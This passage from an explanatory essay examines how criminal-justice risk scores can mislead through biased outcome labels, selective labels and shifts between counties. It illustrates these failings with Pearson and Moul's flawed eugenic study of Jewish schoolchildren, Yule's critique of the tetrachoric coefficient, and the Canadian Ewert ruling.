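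Bronner then examined a less selected group of 505 boys and girls in the court's detention home, including first offenders and children whose own parents had complained about them. She set most of them schoolwork, and gave intelligence tests to those who were behind at school or whom a doctor, teacher or probation officer thought subnormal. She classed 41 of the 505 (8 per cent) as feeble-minded and another 11 as doubtful. Other investigators had reported figures as high as 89 per cent. *Intelligence and Crime*, an encyclopedia article, gives an average of 51 per cent across fifty studies of institutionalised delinquents from 1910 to 1914.

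Selection doesn't explain all of that difference. In a 1931 chapter in *Social Attitudes*, the criminologist Edwin Sutherland showed that the share of delinquents called feeble-minded could range from 34 to 100 per cent depending on the standard the tester chose. Bronner acknowledged that her sample, too, consisted of children whom somebody had caught or reported. But she had shown that the result changed a great deal when the researcher sampled children at an earlier stage, closer to the original behaviour.

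### What today's labels record

Risk scores generally predict one of four events.

| Label | What puts it in the record | What the court usually wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrest | Police arrest the person, whether or not a conviction follows | Will this person commit another crime? |
| Reconviction | A prosecutor brings charges and a court convicts | Will this person commit another crime? |
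| Violent rearrest | Police arrest the person for an offence that the designers count as violent | Will this person hurt someone? |
| Failure to appear | A court notes that the person missed a hearing | Will this person flee to escape the case? |

Reconviction, which is essentially the label Goring used, leaves out arrests that came to nothing, but that doesn't necessarily make it the safest of these outcomes. It depends on everything an arrest depends on, and also on a prosecutor bringing the case and a court convicting. Researchers may also stop counting before a slow case ends.

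Failure to appear depends less on the police, and the court observes it directly. But people miss hearings for many reasons other than flight. They fall ill, can't leave work, can't get to court or never receive the notice. The shoplifter's missed hearing gave him two of his four points on that scale, and he would have received the same two points whether he was hiding from the court or his bus had broken down.

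The label also depends on how the court schedules hearings. Suppose two defendants each have a 5 per cent chance of missing any given hearing. The first has three hearings, so his chance of missing at least one is about 14 per cent. The second has ten, perhaps because the court keeps postponing his case, so his chance is about 40 per cent. A label that records whether someone missed at least one hearing would make the second man look nearly three times as risky, although he is as reliable as the first.

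### When police catch one group more often

Rearrest raises a different problem if the police are more likely to catch offenders from one group than from another. For example, if 400 people in each of two groups of 1,000 released defendants commit one offence before trial, the groups are equally risky in the sense that matters to the court. But the police might make arrests for 30 per cent of the first group's offences and only 20 per cent of the second's.

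| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Commit an offence | 400 | 400 |
| Share of offences leading to arrest | 30% | 20% |
| Arrested | 120 | 80 |
| Arrest rate in the data | 12% | 8% |

A score calibrated to arrest will give the first group an average risk of 12 per cent and the second 8 per cent. If the county detains people whose risk is above 10 per cent, it could jail the first group and send the second home. Someone who tests the score against later arrests will find no fault in it, because 12 and 8 per cent match the recorded arrest rates.

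Dividing each group's arrests by the share of its offences that lead to arrest gives the true number of people who offended, since 120 ÷ 0.3 and 80 ÷ 0.2 both equal 400. But the arrest records don't contain that share. There would also be 120 and 80 arrests if 600 people in the first group and 400 in the second had offended, and 20 per cent of offences in both groups led to arrest. Only evidence from outside the arrest records can distinguish the two cases.

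Leaving group membership out of the score doesn't fully solve the problem, because past arrests carry some of the same information. If everyone in both groups has committed five earlier offences, then at the same arrest rates about 83 per cent of the first group will have at least one earlier arrest, compared with 67 per cent of the second. When the two groups are pooled, the people with an earlier arrest have a 10.2 per cent chance of a new one, and those without have a 9.4 per cent chance. An arrest record therefore predicts a new arrest even though all 2,000 people are equally likely to offend. The difference is small with one yes-or-no input, but a real score may count several facts from the same police records.

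### How large the distortion might be

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to measure this for four scores in current use: two from the PSA (new arrest and new violent arrest), Virginia's pretrial score and a reconviction score called OGRS3. They used court records from Harris County, Texas, for 1992 to 2012 to compute the scores for 10,000 people. They compared Black and White people of the same sex and age band who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. Black people scored higher by 0.5 to 2.8 per cent of a score's range, depending on the tool.

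Matching people on arrests can hide this problem. With the invented arrest rates above, three arrests would correspond to about ten offences for someone in the first group and about fifteen for someone in the second. Giving both people the same score would be lenient towards the second, who has committed more offences, but it would look fair if we compared only their arrests.

Zilka and colleagues therefore estimated the missing offences. They used one national survey in which people reported their own drug use and drunk driving, and another in which victims reported crimes against them and whether an arrest followed. They worked out how often each type of offence led to an arrest in each group, then divided arrests by that rate, as in the example. They assigned a share of the unrecorded offences to people in the Texas data and matched everyone again on recorded and simulated offences together.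 The gap between Black and White people grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 per cent of the score's range. On a scale from 1 to 6, like the PSA's, that would be roughly a quarter to a half of a point, which could move some people into a higher category but would leave many in the same one.

This estimates how large the distortion could plausibly be, and it depends on some strong assumptions. The surveys are national, but the arrests come from one county. Victims don't tell interviewers about every crime. The researchers also had to decide how to distribute offences that nobody had recorded, and they say that estimating any one person's true offending is essentially impossible. A court can use their method to reject the argument that a score must be fair to both groups because people with similar arrest records get similar scores, but not to correct the shoplifter's 5.

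In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) take the objection further, arguing that the published data on COMPAS show who gets arrested, and that rearrest is a biased measure of who reoffends. They are replying to defenders of COMPAS, who have argued that Black defendants score higher partly because they have more prior arrests, which predict reoffending. If rearrest is a biased measure, criminal history isn't a neutral input either. The same police may produce both the earlier and the later arrests, so the two may match closely partly because they reflect the same police practices.

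They also argue that correcting for such bias need not make a score less accurate at predicting actual crime, because its accuracy was only measured against rearrest. That follows if the label is distorted as they describe. But they go too far when they write that reliable data on who commits crimes does not exist. Surveys of victims and offenders are imperfect, but they provide some evidence independent of arrests, and Zilka and colleagues based their estimate on it. Without good evidence, nobody can assume that two groups offend at different rates or at the same rate.

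### Whether violent arrest is a better label

Supporters of risk scores can reply that the problem is much less serious for some offences. Police find drug possession and drunk driving largely by looking for them, so arrests for these offences depend heavily on where officers patrol and whom they stop. A robbery or stabbing usually has a victim who can report it, and officers are unlikely to let a suspect off with a warning. Arrests for serious violence should therefore follow actual behaviour more closely than arrests in general.

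This is a good reason to prefer violent rearrest as a label when a court is worried about violence, but it is still an imperfect record of violence. Many victims never report an assault, especially by someone they live with, and police don't identify every attacker. The label can also cover anything from a shove to a shooting, depending on which offences the score's designers count as violent.

The better label can also be harder to predict, as the PSA's lower AUC for violence in New Mexico suggests, and the inputs may be as flawed as before. The shoplifter's two points towards a violence flag come from a pending charge and an old misdemeanour, neither of which involved violence.

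### What an assessor should demand

The assessor should start with a written definition of the outcome, including which events count, who records them and over what period. For rearrest, the definition should cover whether arrests count if they were for breaking a release condition or if the prosecutor dropped the case. For failure to appear, the assessor needs the number of missed hearings per scheduled hearing and the number of people who returned to court on their own initiative within a few weeks.

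The developer should break the new arrests down by offence and separate those that began with a victim's report from those that began with a patrol or a stop. If the score predicts only the second kind well, it is mostly predicting police activity. The developer should also test the score against at least one other outcome, such as conviction for a serious violent offence, and show whether the same people still rate as high risk.

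The assessor can then ask how unequal policing would have to be to explain the difference in arrest rates between two groups. In the worked example, the first group's rate is one and a half times the second's, so policing would explain the whole difference if the two groups' chances of arrest per offence were in the ratio 30 to 20. Local figures on stops, searches and victims' reports may show whether such a ratio is realistic. If nobody has those figures, the developer can't claim that the difference reflects behaviour.

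The report to the judge should name the recorded event and give its rate, as in "about 40 per cent of people with this score had a new arrest or charge before their case ended". It should not use "dangerous" or "likely to reoffend" for a score that predicts arrests of every kind. A county that wants to detain people because they are dangerous needs a score it has tested against violence, because a rearrest score alone is not enough evidence for that decision.

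## Check whether the data speak for the person being judged

A court can choose the right outcome, count it correctly and still have figures about the wrong people. Before a judge applies the arrest rate for a score of 5 to the shoplifter, an assessor should take three steps:

1. Find out who was in the data and who was missing.
2. Find out whom the researchers compared them with, and whether they measured both sides in the same way.
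3. Ask whether the result carries over to another population, and then to one person.

Pearson and his assistant Margaret Moul went wrong at every step in their study of Jewish immigrant children.

### One school in East London

Around 1910, Pearson and Moul examined pupils at the Jews' Free School in East London, which taught many children whose families had fled Russia and Poland. From 1925 they published the results as evidence on whether Britain should restrict immigration. Hooton (1926), an American anthropologist who admired the work, gave the sample as about 600 boys and nearly as many girls.

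*Karl Pearson and Eugenics* (Delzell and Poliak, 2012) reports that Pearson and Moul called these pupils "a fair random sample of the population". A random sample is drawn by chance, with a known probability of selecting each member of the population. Pearson and Moul had used one school that let them in, and they admitted choosing Jewish immigrants partly because "material was readily available". The pupils shared a neighbourhood and a set of teachers, so measuring more of them could not have shown how Jewish children were doing in Leeds or Manchester. The data were also about fifteen years old when Pearson and Moul used them to advise on future immigrants.

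Many of the pupils were probably brothers and sisters, but Pearson and Moul counted each child as a separate piece of evidence. Siblings tend to be alike, so a second child from the same family adds less information than a child from a new one. The usual correction multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of children per family and r is the correlation between siblings. With three children per family and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 2. On those assumptions, 1,200 pupils would provide no more information about the average than 600 unrelated children, and the margin of error would be about 1.4 times as wide as one calculated as if the pupils were unrelated. Pearson believed that intelligence was strongly inherited, so he had more reason than most to expect siblings to be alike.

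### The missing comparison group

Pearson and Moul examined only Jewish children. They took their figures for Gentile children from other researchers and rarely gave the sample sizes. Those researchers had sometimes collected the figures five or ten years earlier or later. Hooton described the comparison children as coming from similar districts, but their families were probably quite different. Delzell and Poliak quote a 1936 review by Moshe Brill, who noted that only 6 per cent of the Jewish children's fathers were native-born or naturalised and that about 72 per cent did low-grade labour.

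The measure of intelligence made the comparison worse. Teachers rated their own pupils on a scale that Pearson had designed, from "very able" down to "mentally defective". Pearson and Moul said that it was a measure of "innate mental power, not of acquired knowledge", and that it agreed well with the Binet-Simon intelligence tests. But teachers judge a child partly against the other children they know. The same boy might seem intelligent in a weak school and slow in a strong one, so differences in ratings between schools partly reflect differences in the teachers' standards.

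The study's own totals gave reason to doubt that its scale measured the inborn ability of a race. Teachers rated 53 per cent of the boys "intelligent" or better, but only 33 per cent of the girls. If many of these children were brothers and sisters, their shared ancestry can't explain a gap of 20 percentage points. The boys' teachers may have been more generous, or the girls may have had less chance to learn.

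The results also depended on which Gentile children Pearson and Moul used for comparison. Hooton reported that the Jewish girls did worse than Gentile girls in every type of council school, while the Jewish boys did worse than Gentile boys in average schools but better than those in poor schools. Since most of the fathers were labourers, the poor schools, where the Jewish boys did better, were probably the closest match. Pearson and Moul nevertheless combined the sexes and called the Jewish population "somewhat inferior physically and mentally". Equal results would not have satisfied them either, since, according to *Statistical Prejudice*, they would accept immigration only if the newcomers were "markedly superior" in intelligence.

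Pearson knew that observers could differ in this way. In a 1912 lecture to public health officers, summarised in the Legacies of Eugenics project's *Pearson (1912) Eugenics and Public Health*, he warned that one investigator might report a characteristic in 8 per cent of a district's people and another in 25 per cent. He blamed this on investigators' different standards of judgement, which he called their "personal equation". In the same lecture, he criticised a doctor for basing a theory of tuberculosis on only 79 cases.

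### Pearson and Moul's objections to someone else's sample

Pearson and Moul noticed that a sample was narrow when they disliked its result. They found that the Jewish pupils had healthier neck glands than Gentile children, which suggested some resistance to tuberculosis. William Feldman had published London death rates that supported this: 13.3 per 10,000 among Jews and 17.9 among Gentiles. Pearson and Moul objected that his figures came only from the borough of Whitechapel and couldn't represent all of London's Jews. They added that he might not have adjusted for age, though they didn't know whether an adjustment would raise or lower the difference. Both were fair questions, but by the same standard Pearson and Moul couldn't generalise from a school.

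Pearson and Moul preferred figures from two Polish towns, where 20.5 and 30.6 Jews per 10,000 had died of tuberculosis each year between 1896 and 1902. Delzell and Poliak point out that Pearson and Moul gave no rates for non-Jews in the same towns, so the figures can't separate the effect of being Jewish from the effect of living there. Pearson and Moul also suggested that Jews might die less often only because the disease lasted longer in them, which could leave them a "less efficient" population. On that reasoning, both high and low death rates counted against Jewish immigrants. Feldman replied in 1926 that Jewish patients at a sanatorium had recovered more often than Gentile ones.

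Their last piece of evidence, a difference in tuberculosis rates, may be weaker than it looks. They reported active tuberculosis in 1.62 per cent of Jewish boys, while school medical reports gave at most 0.74 per cent for Gentile boys. If the Jewish figure came from the 600 or so boys at the school, it represents about ten cases, far fewer than the 79 that Pearson had thought too few in 1912. The laboratory had also appointed its own examiners for the Jewish children, and they may have examined them more thoroughly than a school doctor would on a routine visit.

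With this episode in mind, if a vendor dismisses an unfavourable study because the sample was too small, too old or too local, an assessor should ask whether the same objection applies to the vendor's own study.

### A comparison within the same schools

In 1927 Mary Davies and A. G. Hughes published a much better comparison. They chose several schools that had both Jewish and non-Jewish pupils from similar social classes, and gave the children standardised tests. *Scientific 'Race' Thinking and Migration* (Schaffer, 2003) reports that they found the Jewish children, especially the boys, "definitely superior" on average in general intelligence, English and arithmetic.

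Davies and Hughes also tried Pearson's scale. Within these schools, Jewish children were rated higher on it too in many categories, the opposite of what Pearson had found. Davies and Hughes concluded that teachers' estimates of intelligence don't transfer from one school to another. The main fault probably lay in Pearson and Moul's comparison, since the scale produced a different result when both groups attended the same schools.

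Brill thought most of the age groups in their study were too small to support general conclusions, and said the study had not ruled out a language handicap. Such a handicap would more likely have lowered the Jewish children's scores than raised them. JTA's *Average Intelligence Among Jewish Children Higher Than Among Non Jewish* reports that J. B. Maller's later review of about fifteen studies also found a higher average among Jewish children.

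None of this shows that Jewish children were innately cleverer, since families in the same school can still differ in many ways. Davies and Hughes also did not reach their result by giving up the idea of racial differences in intelligence. A year later Hughes wrote that people generally accepted the difference between Jews and non-Jews as "an axiomatic truth". His beliefs about race were fairly close to Pearson's, but he had compared children in the same schools.

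### The outcomes of detained defendants

Pearson and Moul could have visited another school for more data, but a county testing a risk score can't observe what detained defendants would have done if it had released them. Researchers call this gap *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that earlier bail decisions hide the outcomes the score is supposed to predict.

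The New Mexico validation of the PSA has this gap, and it also covered only felony cases. The study included nobody with a charge like the shoplifter's, unless he took something valuable enough to make his charge a felony.

Suppose 1,000 defendants in a county score 5. Judges release 600 of them, and police rearrest 240 of those released, or 40 per cent. The rate for all 1,000 depends on how many of the other 400 would have been rearrested if released.

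| Rearrest rate the 400 detained people would have had | Rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 24% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 48% |
| 100% | 64% |

If judges detained the 400 because of real warning signs that the score leaves out, the true rate is probably above 40 per cent. If the 400 stayed in jail because they couldn't pay bail, it may be close to 40 per cent or lower. We can't tell from the records of released people which row of the table is right, because those records fit every row equally well.

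Selective labels can also distort the points a score gives for a particular fact. Judges might release people with a pending charge only if they have a steady job or a relative who promises to bring them to court. In the data, people with pending charges would then look safer than they usually are, and the designers would give a pending charge too few points. The shoplifter has a pending charge, so his score would be too low unless he also had a steady job or such a relative.

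Updating the score with new cases may not help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model accepts only one type of person, and everyone it accepts does well. Each time the designers retrain the model on the people it accepted, it moves towards the most extreme setting available, because the data include nobody it rejected.

Correcting other errors in the data does not fill the gap. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) describes software that adjusts for wrongly recorded outcomes and applies it to Virginia's pretrial tool. Even after the adjustment, the researchers could check their predictions only on released defendants. Their model gave an average risk of 19.4 per cent to those who later failed and 13.4 per cent to those who didn't, a fairly small difference.

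### Ways to estimate what is missing

Researchers can compare judges to estimate how often some detained people would be rearrested if released. Suppose a court assigns cases by rota, so that two judges see similar defendants. The strict judge releases 60 out of every 100, and police rearrest 15 of them. The lenient judge releases 90, and police rearrest 30. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the extra 30 people account for the extra 15 rearrests. Their rearrest rate is 50 per cent, twice that of the people the strict judge released.

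This method gives an estimate for people whom some judges detain and others release, but not for the ten in every hundred whom both judges detain. It also fails if the judges disagree about who is dangerous, since the lenient judge may be detaining some people the strict judge would release.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) lists other approaches. Some researchers compare defendants just above and below a score's cut-off, who are nearly alike but may get different decisions. Others compare courts that adopted a tool at different times, or rely on surveys.

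Imai and colleagues' own evidence comes from a randomised trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. The trial randomised whether a judge saw the PSA, but judges still chose whom to release, so the problem of selective labels remained. The researchers dealt with it by collecting everything the judges had seen. Utah judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing, so the researchers could obtain the charges, the police officer's sworn statement and the criminal records. This let them compare defendants who had similar files but received different decisions.

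That comparison is valid only if the judges had no further reasons related to the defendant's risk. This assumption is fairly believable when the judge has only a file to read. It would be much harder to defend in a court where the judge watches the defendant and hears from his lawyer.

The raw figures show why the assumption matters. Among defendants whom the PSA recommended for release but whose judge had not seen the PSA, police rearrested 9.8 per cent of those released without cash bail and 14.0 per cent of those given cash bail. The judges may have noticed a risk that the PSA missed, or cash bail and time in jail may have made some people more likely to be rearrested. The two percentages alone don't show which explanation is right.

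Even this trial left out some people with records from other states, because Utah's software could not produce a PSA for them. A defendant with an out-of-state record would need separate evidence.

### When a score moves to a new place

The PSA gives the same points for the same facts in every county, but a score of 5 need not correspond to the same probability of arrest in each one.

If a second county has the same mix of people as the invented group of 1,000 defendants described earlier, but its police make half as many arrests, the rearrest rates for high and low risk will be 20 and 7.5 per cent instead of 40 and 15. The AUC will fall only slightly, from about 0.63 to 0.61. A vendor could truthfully report that the score ranks people almost as well in the second county, but a judge who still read "high risk" as 40 per cent would think the risk of rearrest was twice what it is.

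The county can correct those percentages by working out the rates from its own cases. This won't be enough if the facts used in the score no longer predict outcomes the way they did. If a court starts sending reminders by text message, for example, a missed hearing from before the change may become a weaker predictor of another. The designers would then have to revise the points as well as the percentages.

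Medical researchers have measured this kind of decline. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) tested surgical prediction models on six groups of patients. The more the new patients differed from those used to build a model, the worse its predicted probabilities matched what happened. A model that passed its test at one hospital could therefore fail at another. The problem is probably harder for risk scores, because counties differ in their police and courts as well as their defendants.

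A county therefore needs its own validation study, repeated every few years, with separate results for the main groups it will judge. According to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), California law meets part of this need by requiring regular validation of pretrial tools, and the state's disclosure rules cover predictive accuracy and results by type of offence.

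Small groups often give uncertain results. If the true rearrest rate in a group is 40 per cent, a study of 100 people from that group could easily record anything from 30 to 50 per cent. With 400 people, the range narrows to about 35 to 45 per cent. A developer who says a study "found no difference" between groups should also say how large a difference the study could have detected.

### *Ewert v. Canada*

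Often somebody has to decide whether officials may use a score even though the study hasn't been done. The Supreme Court of Canada faced this question in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that prison officials used on him, including a psychopathy checklist and several scales for predicting violent or sexual reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools on mostly non-Indigenous people. Officials had considered results from some of them when deciding on Ewert's security level, his requests for escorted absences and whether to recommend parole.

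Ewert could not show that the tools were wrong about him. His expert witness, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought they probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people, but he couldn't say whether the difference was trivial or serious. A 2013 study had suggested that the psychopathy checklist predicted Indigenous prisoners' reoffending. Hart gave the study little weight, partly because the sample was small.

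The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he hadn't proved that the tools were likely to give false results. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed by seven to two. Canadian law required the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners accurate. Officials had known about the concerns since 2000. They had investigated other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but had done no research on these five. The court held that if officials wanted to keep using the five tools, they had to find out whether the tools worked differently for Indigenous people.

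The government argued that such tools were valuable because they were more objective than a clinician's opinion. The majority answered that if scientists could validate the tools, officials had all the more reason to check them. It also pointed out that a tool could underestimate the risk for some groups and so endanger the public.

The ruling had limits. The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims because nobody had shown that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. The dissenting judges thought the law's word "information" covered only facts such as a prisoner's age or criminal record. The court's plain-language summary, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), notes that Ewert would still have to bring a separate case to challenge any particular decision. According to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada*, officials had closed his complaint in 2005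 with a promise to review their tools. Judges relied on that promise when they dismissed an earlier case in 2007, but the officials never completed the research.

American courts don't have to follow *Ewert*, which depended on the wording of a Canadian statute, but its reasoning is still a sound rule for an assessor. People who want to use a score to restrict someone's liberty should have to show that it works for people like him, because they can commission the research and he usually can't. Pearson's scale would have failed this test, since he and Moul gave no evidence that teachers' ratings measured inborn ability in the children of recent immigrants.

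### From the herd to one person

Even a perfect validation study gives only a rate for a group. Pearson and Moul admitted that some of the immigrants' children had done brilliantly at school, but argued that no cattle breeder would buy a whole herd in the hope of finding "one or two fine specimens".

Immigration officials can examine people one at a time, as Pearson and Moul had just done with more than a thousand children, so they don't have to go by the average like a breeder who must take the whole herd or none of it. The teachers had rated 98 of the 607 boys, about one in six, "capable" or "very able", and Britain could have looked for such able immigrants if it wanted them. Pearson did think that exceptional people mattered, since *Statistical Prejudice* quotes him complaining in 1901 that Britain no longer produced enough of them.

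A judge also deals with one person at a time, but can't yet know what matters most, which is whether that person will commit another crime. For the shoplifter, the best available evidence may be what happened to people like him. That makes the judge's position more difficult than Pearson's, and the use of a group rate easier to understand.

There is still a serious argument against jailing the shoplifter because of that rate. If about 40 in 100 people with his score get arrested again, detaining all of them means jailing about 60 who would have had no new arrest. A larger study could estimate the rate more precisely, but it would not show which 40 people would be arrested. He also has no control over what the others did. No court would convict him of theft merely because most people with his record were thieves, and it seems odd that similar evidence should be enough to jail him for a crime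 that has not happened.

Defenders of scores reply that judges also generalise from groups. A judge who thinks that young men with pending charges tend to get into more trouble is relying on how other people behaved, usually from memory. That memory is also subject to selective labels, because the judge never learns how the people he detained would have behaved if released. With a score, the generalisation is at least written down, so others can test it.

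**This reply is right about prediction, but it doesn't justify detention.** Any forecast about the shoplifter must rely on what other people did, so it makes little sense to reject a score for that reason and then trust a judge's hunch. But if a 40 per cent chance of arrest is too weak a reason to jail someone, it is still too weak when a judge estimates it by intuition. The argument counts against preventive detention in general, and the score only makes it easier to see how many people would be jailed unnecessarily.

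There is also no single correct group for the shoplifter. Suppose that 30 of the 100 people with his score have steady jobs, and police rearrest six of them, or 20 per cent. They then rearrest 34 of the other 70, or 49 per cent. If he has a steady job, the 20 per cent looks more relevant than the overall 40 per cent. But it comes from only 30 people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 34 per cent. Adding more facts about him makes the group more like him but also smaller, and eventually he is the only person in it.

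For this reason, a hearing can add something that a score can't. The shoplifter's lawyer might show that he was in hospital on the day of the hearing he missed. Without that missed hearing, he would have six points for new arrest instead of seven, and his score would fall from 5 to 4. The judge would still be judging the shoplifter by a group, but one that fits him better, and he would have had a chance to argue about which group to use.

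## Check whether another summary of the same data changes the verdict

Even a score that predicts the right event from data on the right people can look good or bad depending on which figure someone quotes. The next check is to summarise the original counts in other reasonable ways and see whether the conclusion changes.

### A table of 607 boys

Pearson and Moul wanted to know whether Britain would get more intelligent children by admitting only immigrants who could read. They compared teachers' ratings of the pupils at the Jews' Free School with the parents' literacy. Delzell and Poliak reprint the result for the boys.

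| Parents | Rated intelligent or better | Rated slow or worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both literate | 164 | 122 | 286 |
| One or both illiterate | 155 | 166 | 321 |

Teachers rated 57 per cent of the boys with two literate parents intelligent or better, and 48 per cent of the others. At least four statistics describe that gap:

- *Phi* is the ordinary correlation coefficient, worked out by counting each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0. Here it is about 0.09.
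- *Yule's Q* compares the table's two diagonals. 164 × 166 is 27,224, and 122 × 155 is 18,910. The difference between these products, divided by their sum, is about 0.18.
- The *tetrachoric coefficient*, which Pearson and Moul reported, estimates the correlation between two hidden scales that supposedly lie behind the categories. These counts give about 0.14, and Delzell and Poliak were able to reproduce Pearson and Moul's figure from them.
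- The *p-value* is the chance of a gap at least this large if literacy and ratings were unrelated. It is about 0.03.

Q is twice as large as phi for the same boys, so someone who wanted the relation to sound strong could quote Q. The p-value doesn't measure strength. With ten times as many boys and the same percentages, phi would still be 0.09, but the p-value would fall far below one in a million.

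Pearson and Moul's full table had seven ratings and three groups of parents. According to Delzell and Poliak, they analysed that table first, were dissatisfied because they found nothing significant, and then merged categories to produce this one. The original counts survive, so anyone can try merging the categories differently.

| What to compare | Boys with more literate parents | Other boys | p-value |
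|---|---|---|---|
| "Intelligent" or better, both parents literate against the rest | 57% | 48% | 0.03 |
| "Capable" or better, both parents literate against the rest | 17% | 15% | 0.61 |
| "Dull" or worse, both parents literate against the rest | 10% | 16% | 0.08 |
| "Intelligent" or better, at least one literate parent against none | 54% | 44% | 0.12 |

Only the published version falls below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, so a reader who saw only that version would think the evidence stronger than it was. The table doesn't prove that Pearson and Moul chose that version for its result, because it is also the most natural one. It splits the boys almost in half, which gives the test its best chance of finding a difference.

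The girls' table shows no clear relation. Teachers rated 36 per cent of the girls with two literate parents intelligent or better, and 30 per cent of the others, a difference with a p-value of 0.21. Pearson and Moul wrote that the boys' result "confirms" the girls'. Delzell and Poliak object that a significant result in one set of data can't confirm an insignificant one in another. A fairer test combines both tables but compares each child only with others of the same sex. It gives a p-value of about 0.01, so Pearson and Moul may have been right that a slight relation existed. Even this p-value is too low, because the test treats siblings as unrelated children.

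Pearson and Moul called the relation slight and concluded that a literacy test would hardly raise the intelligence of the next generation. They then asked whether an illiterate man could make a good citizen, which left them a reason to exclude him anyway. An assessor reading a study like this should ask its authors which result would have changed their recommendation.

### Hidden bell curves

Pearson invented the tetrachoric coefficient in 1900 for traits that people can put in order but can't easily measure, such as the shade of a horse's coat. For the boys it works like this:

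1. Assume that intelligence follows a bell curve, and that the teachers cut it in two. About 53 per cent of the boys were "intelligent" or better, so the cut lies just below the middle.
2. Assume that parents' literacy also follows a bell curve. About 47 per cent of the boys had two literate parents, so this cut lies just above the middle.
3. Find the correlation between the two curves that would put 164 boys in the top left cell. With no correlation there would be about 150, and with a perfect one there would be 286. A correlation of about 0.14 gives 164.

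The choice of coefficient matters a great deal when one category is rare, but little when both cuts are near the middle. Goring used this method to get his correlation of 0.66 between criminality and "defective intelligence". Phi for the same table is 0.23, and Q is 0.92. A reader could therefore call the relation weak, fairly strong or almost perfect, depending on the coefficient.

Goring's table has only 115 "defective" men in 10,000, so phi could not have exceeded 0.39 even if courts had convicted every one of them. Q would then have been 1, no matter how many other men the courts had also convicted. The 0.66 depends on the bell curves, and the four counts in the table cannot show whether those curves exist.

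That last problem was central to a bitter dispute among British statisticians. In one example, Pearson had treated death and recovery from smallpox as two parts of one scale of resistance to the disease. Yule, who had devised Q, objected in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes* (1912) that of the people who died, "no one of them is more dead or less dead than another". He thought the method gave, at best, a "hypothetical correlation between supposititious variables".

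Yule also found data that could test the assumption. Pearson had studied the inheritance of eye colour using eight shades, which he merged into light and dark to calculate his coefficient. If the bell curves were real, it should hardly matter where Pearson divided light from dark. Yule tried 16 combinations of dividing lines for pairs of brothers, and the coefficient ranged from 0.24 to 0.52, the value Pearson had published. When Yule instead treated the eight shades as equal steps and calculated an ordinary correlation, he got 0.28. For parents and children, he estimated about a third, compared with Pearson's figure of about a half.

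The size of these coefficients mattered for eugenics because Pearson used them as evidence of how strongly people inherit their traits. He put them in the same tables as ordinary correlations for measured traits, without warning readers that the two might not be comparable. In a 1903 lecture on the inheritance of mental and moral characteristics, he gave a figure of 0.54 for brothers' eye colour, close to his earlier 0.52. Yule pointed out that the earlier figure used one dividing line and the later one averaged four. He thought the later figure would have been about 0.64 with a single line, and the two studies would no longer have seemed to agree.

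Pearson's method had defenders at the meeting where Yule read his paper. Major Greenwood argued that smallpox did come in degrees, since doctors could grade the rash from very sparse to confluent, and the grades looked like part of a smooth curve. E. C. Snow compared the methods on the heights of fathers and sons, which roughly follow a bell curve and had a true correlation of 0.52. Six ways of dividing the heights into two groups gave tetrachoric coefficients between 0.52 and 0.59, while Q gave 0.64 to 0.71. Q also varied at least as much as Pearson's coefficient on the brothers' eyes.

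So Pearson's coefficient is a good estimate when the hidden curves exist, and Yule was right that somebody has to show they do. A hidden scale is fairly plausible for the teachers' ratings but much less so for Goring's convictions, since a court either convicts a man or doesn't.

### Whether eugenics explains the choice

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in his 1981 book *Statistics in Britain* that eugenics shaped the content of this mathematics as well as the motives for doing it. On his account, Pearson needed to compare the inheritance of unmeasured traits, such as intelligence, with that of measured ones, such as height, and a coefficient that worked like an ordinary correlation let him do so. Yule had no such programme and was content with a coefficient that only described the table.

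In *Hereditary Genius*, a review of MacKenzie's book, Edwards praised the history but thought the social theory unnecessary. He granted that a scientist's background influences what he works on, but argued that this doesn't amount to a law about which ideas he will have. He also noted that MacKenzie ended up claiming only that Pearson's beliefs "matched" the interests of his class. *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics* goes further and rejects as false the claim that Pearson's new statistics arose from problems of eugenics. Pearson ran his biometric and eugenics laboratories separately, in different rooms.

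MacKenzie's explanation fits Pearson's use of the coefficient better than his invention of it. Pearson also applied it to horses, smallpox and diphtheria treatment, which suggests he wanted a general tool. But the eugenic programme gave him a strong reason to keep reporting it as a plain correlation after his own tests had cast doubt on the bell-curve assumption. His 1900 paper had tried the method on heights and found that the results varied with the cut point by more than chance would explain. He and Moul were still using the coefficient in 1925, 13 years after Yule's paper.

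Yule showed the fault in Pearson's coefficient by moving the dividing line. That test would have worked just as well on a coefficient invented by an opponent of eugenics, so an assessor doesn't need to determine Pearson's motives.

### Rows, columns and COMPAS

Yule's paper also contains a simpler puzzle, about vaccination and recovery in three sets of smallpox patients.

| | Recovered, vaccinated | Recovered, unvaccinated | Gap | Vaccinated, among recoveries | Vaccinated, among deaths | Gap |
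|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield | 95% | 50% | 45 points | 93% | 42% | 51 points |
| Leicester | 99% | 88% | 11 points | 59% | 10% | 49 points |
| Two London hospitals | 92% | 56% | 36 points | 85% | 39% | 47 points |

Leicester ranks far behind the London hospitals if we compare recovery rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated patients, but slightly ahead if we compare vaccination rates between patients who recovered and those who died. The rankings differ because the places differed in how many patients were vaccinated and how many died.

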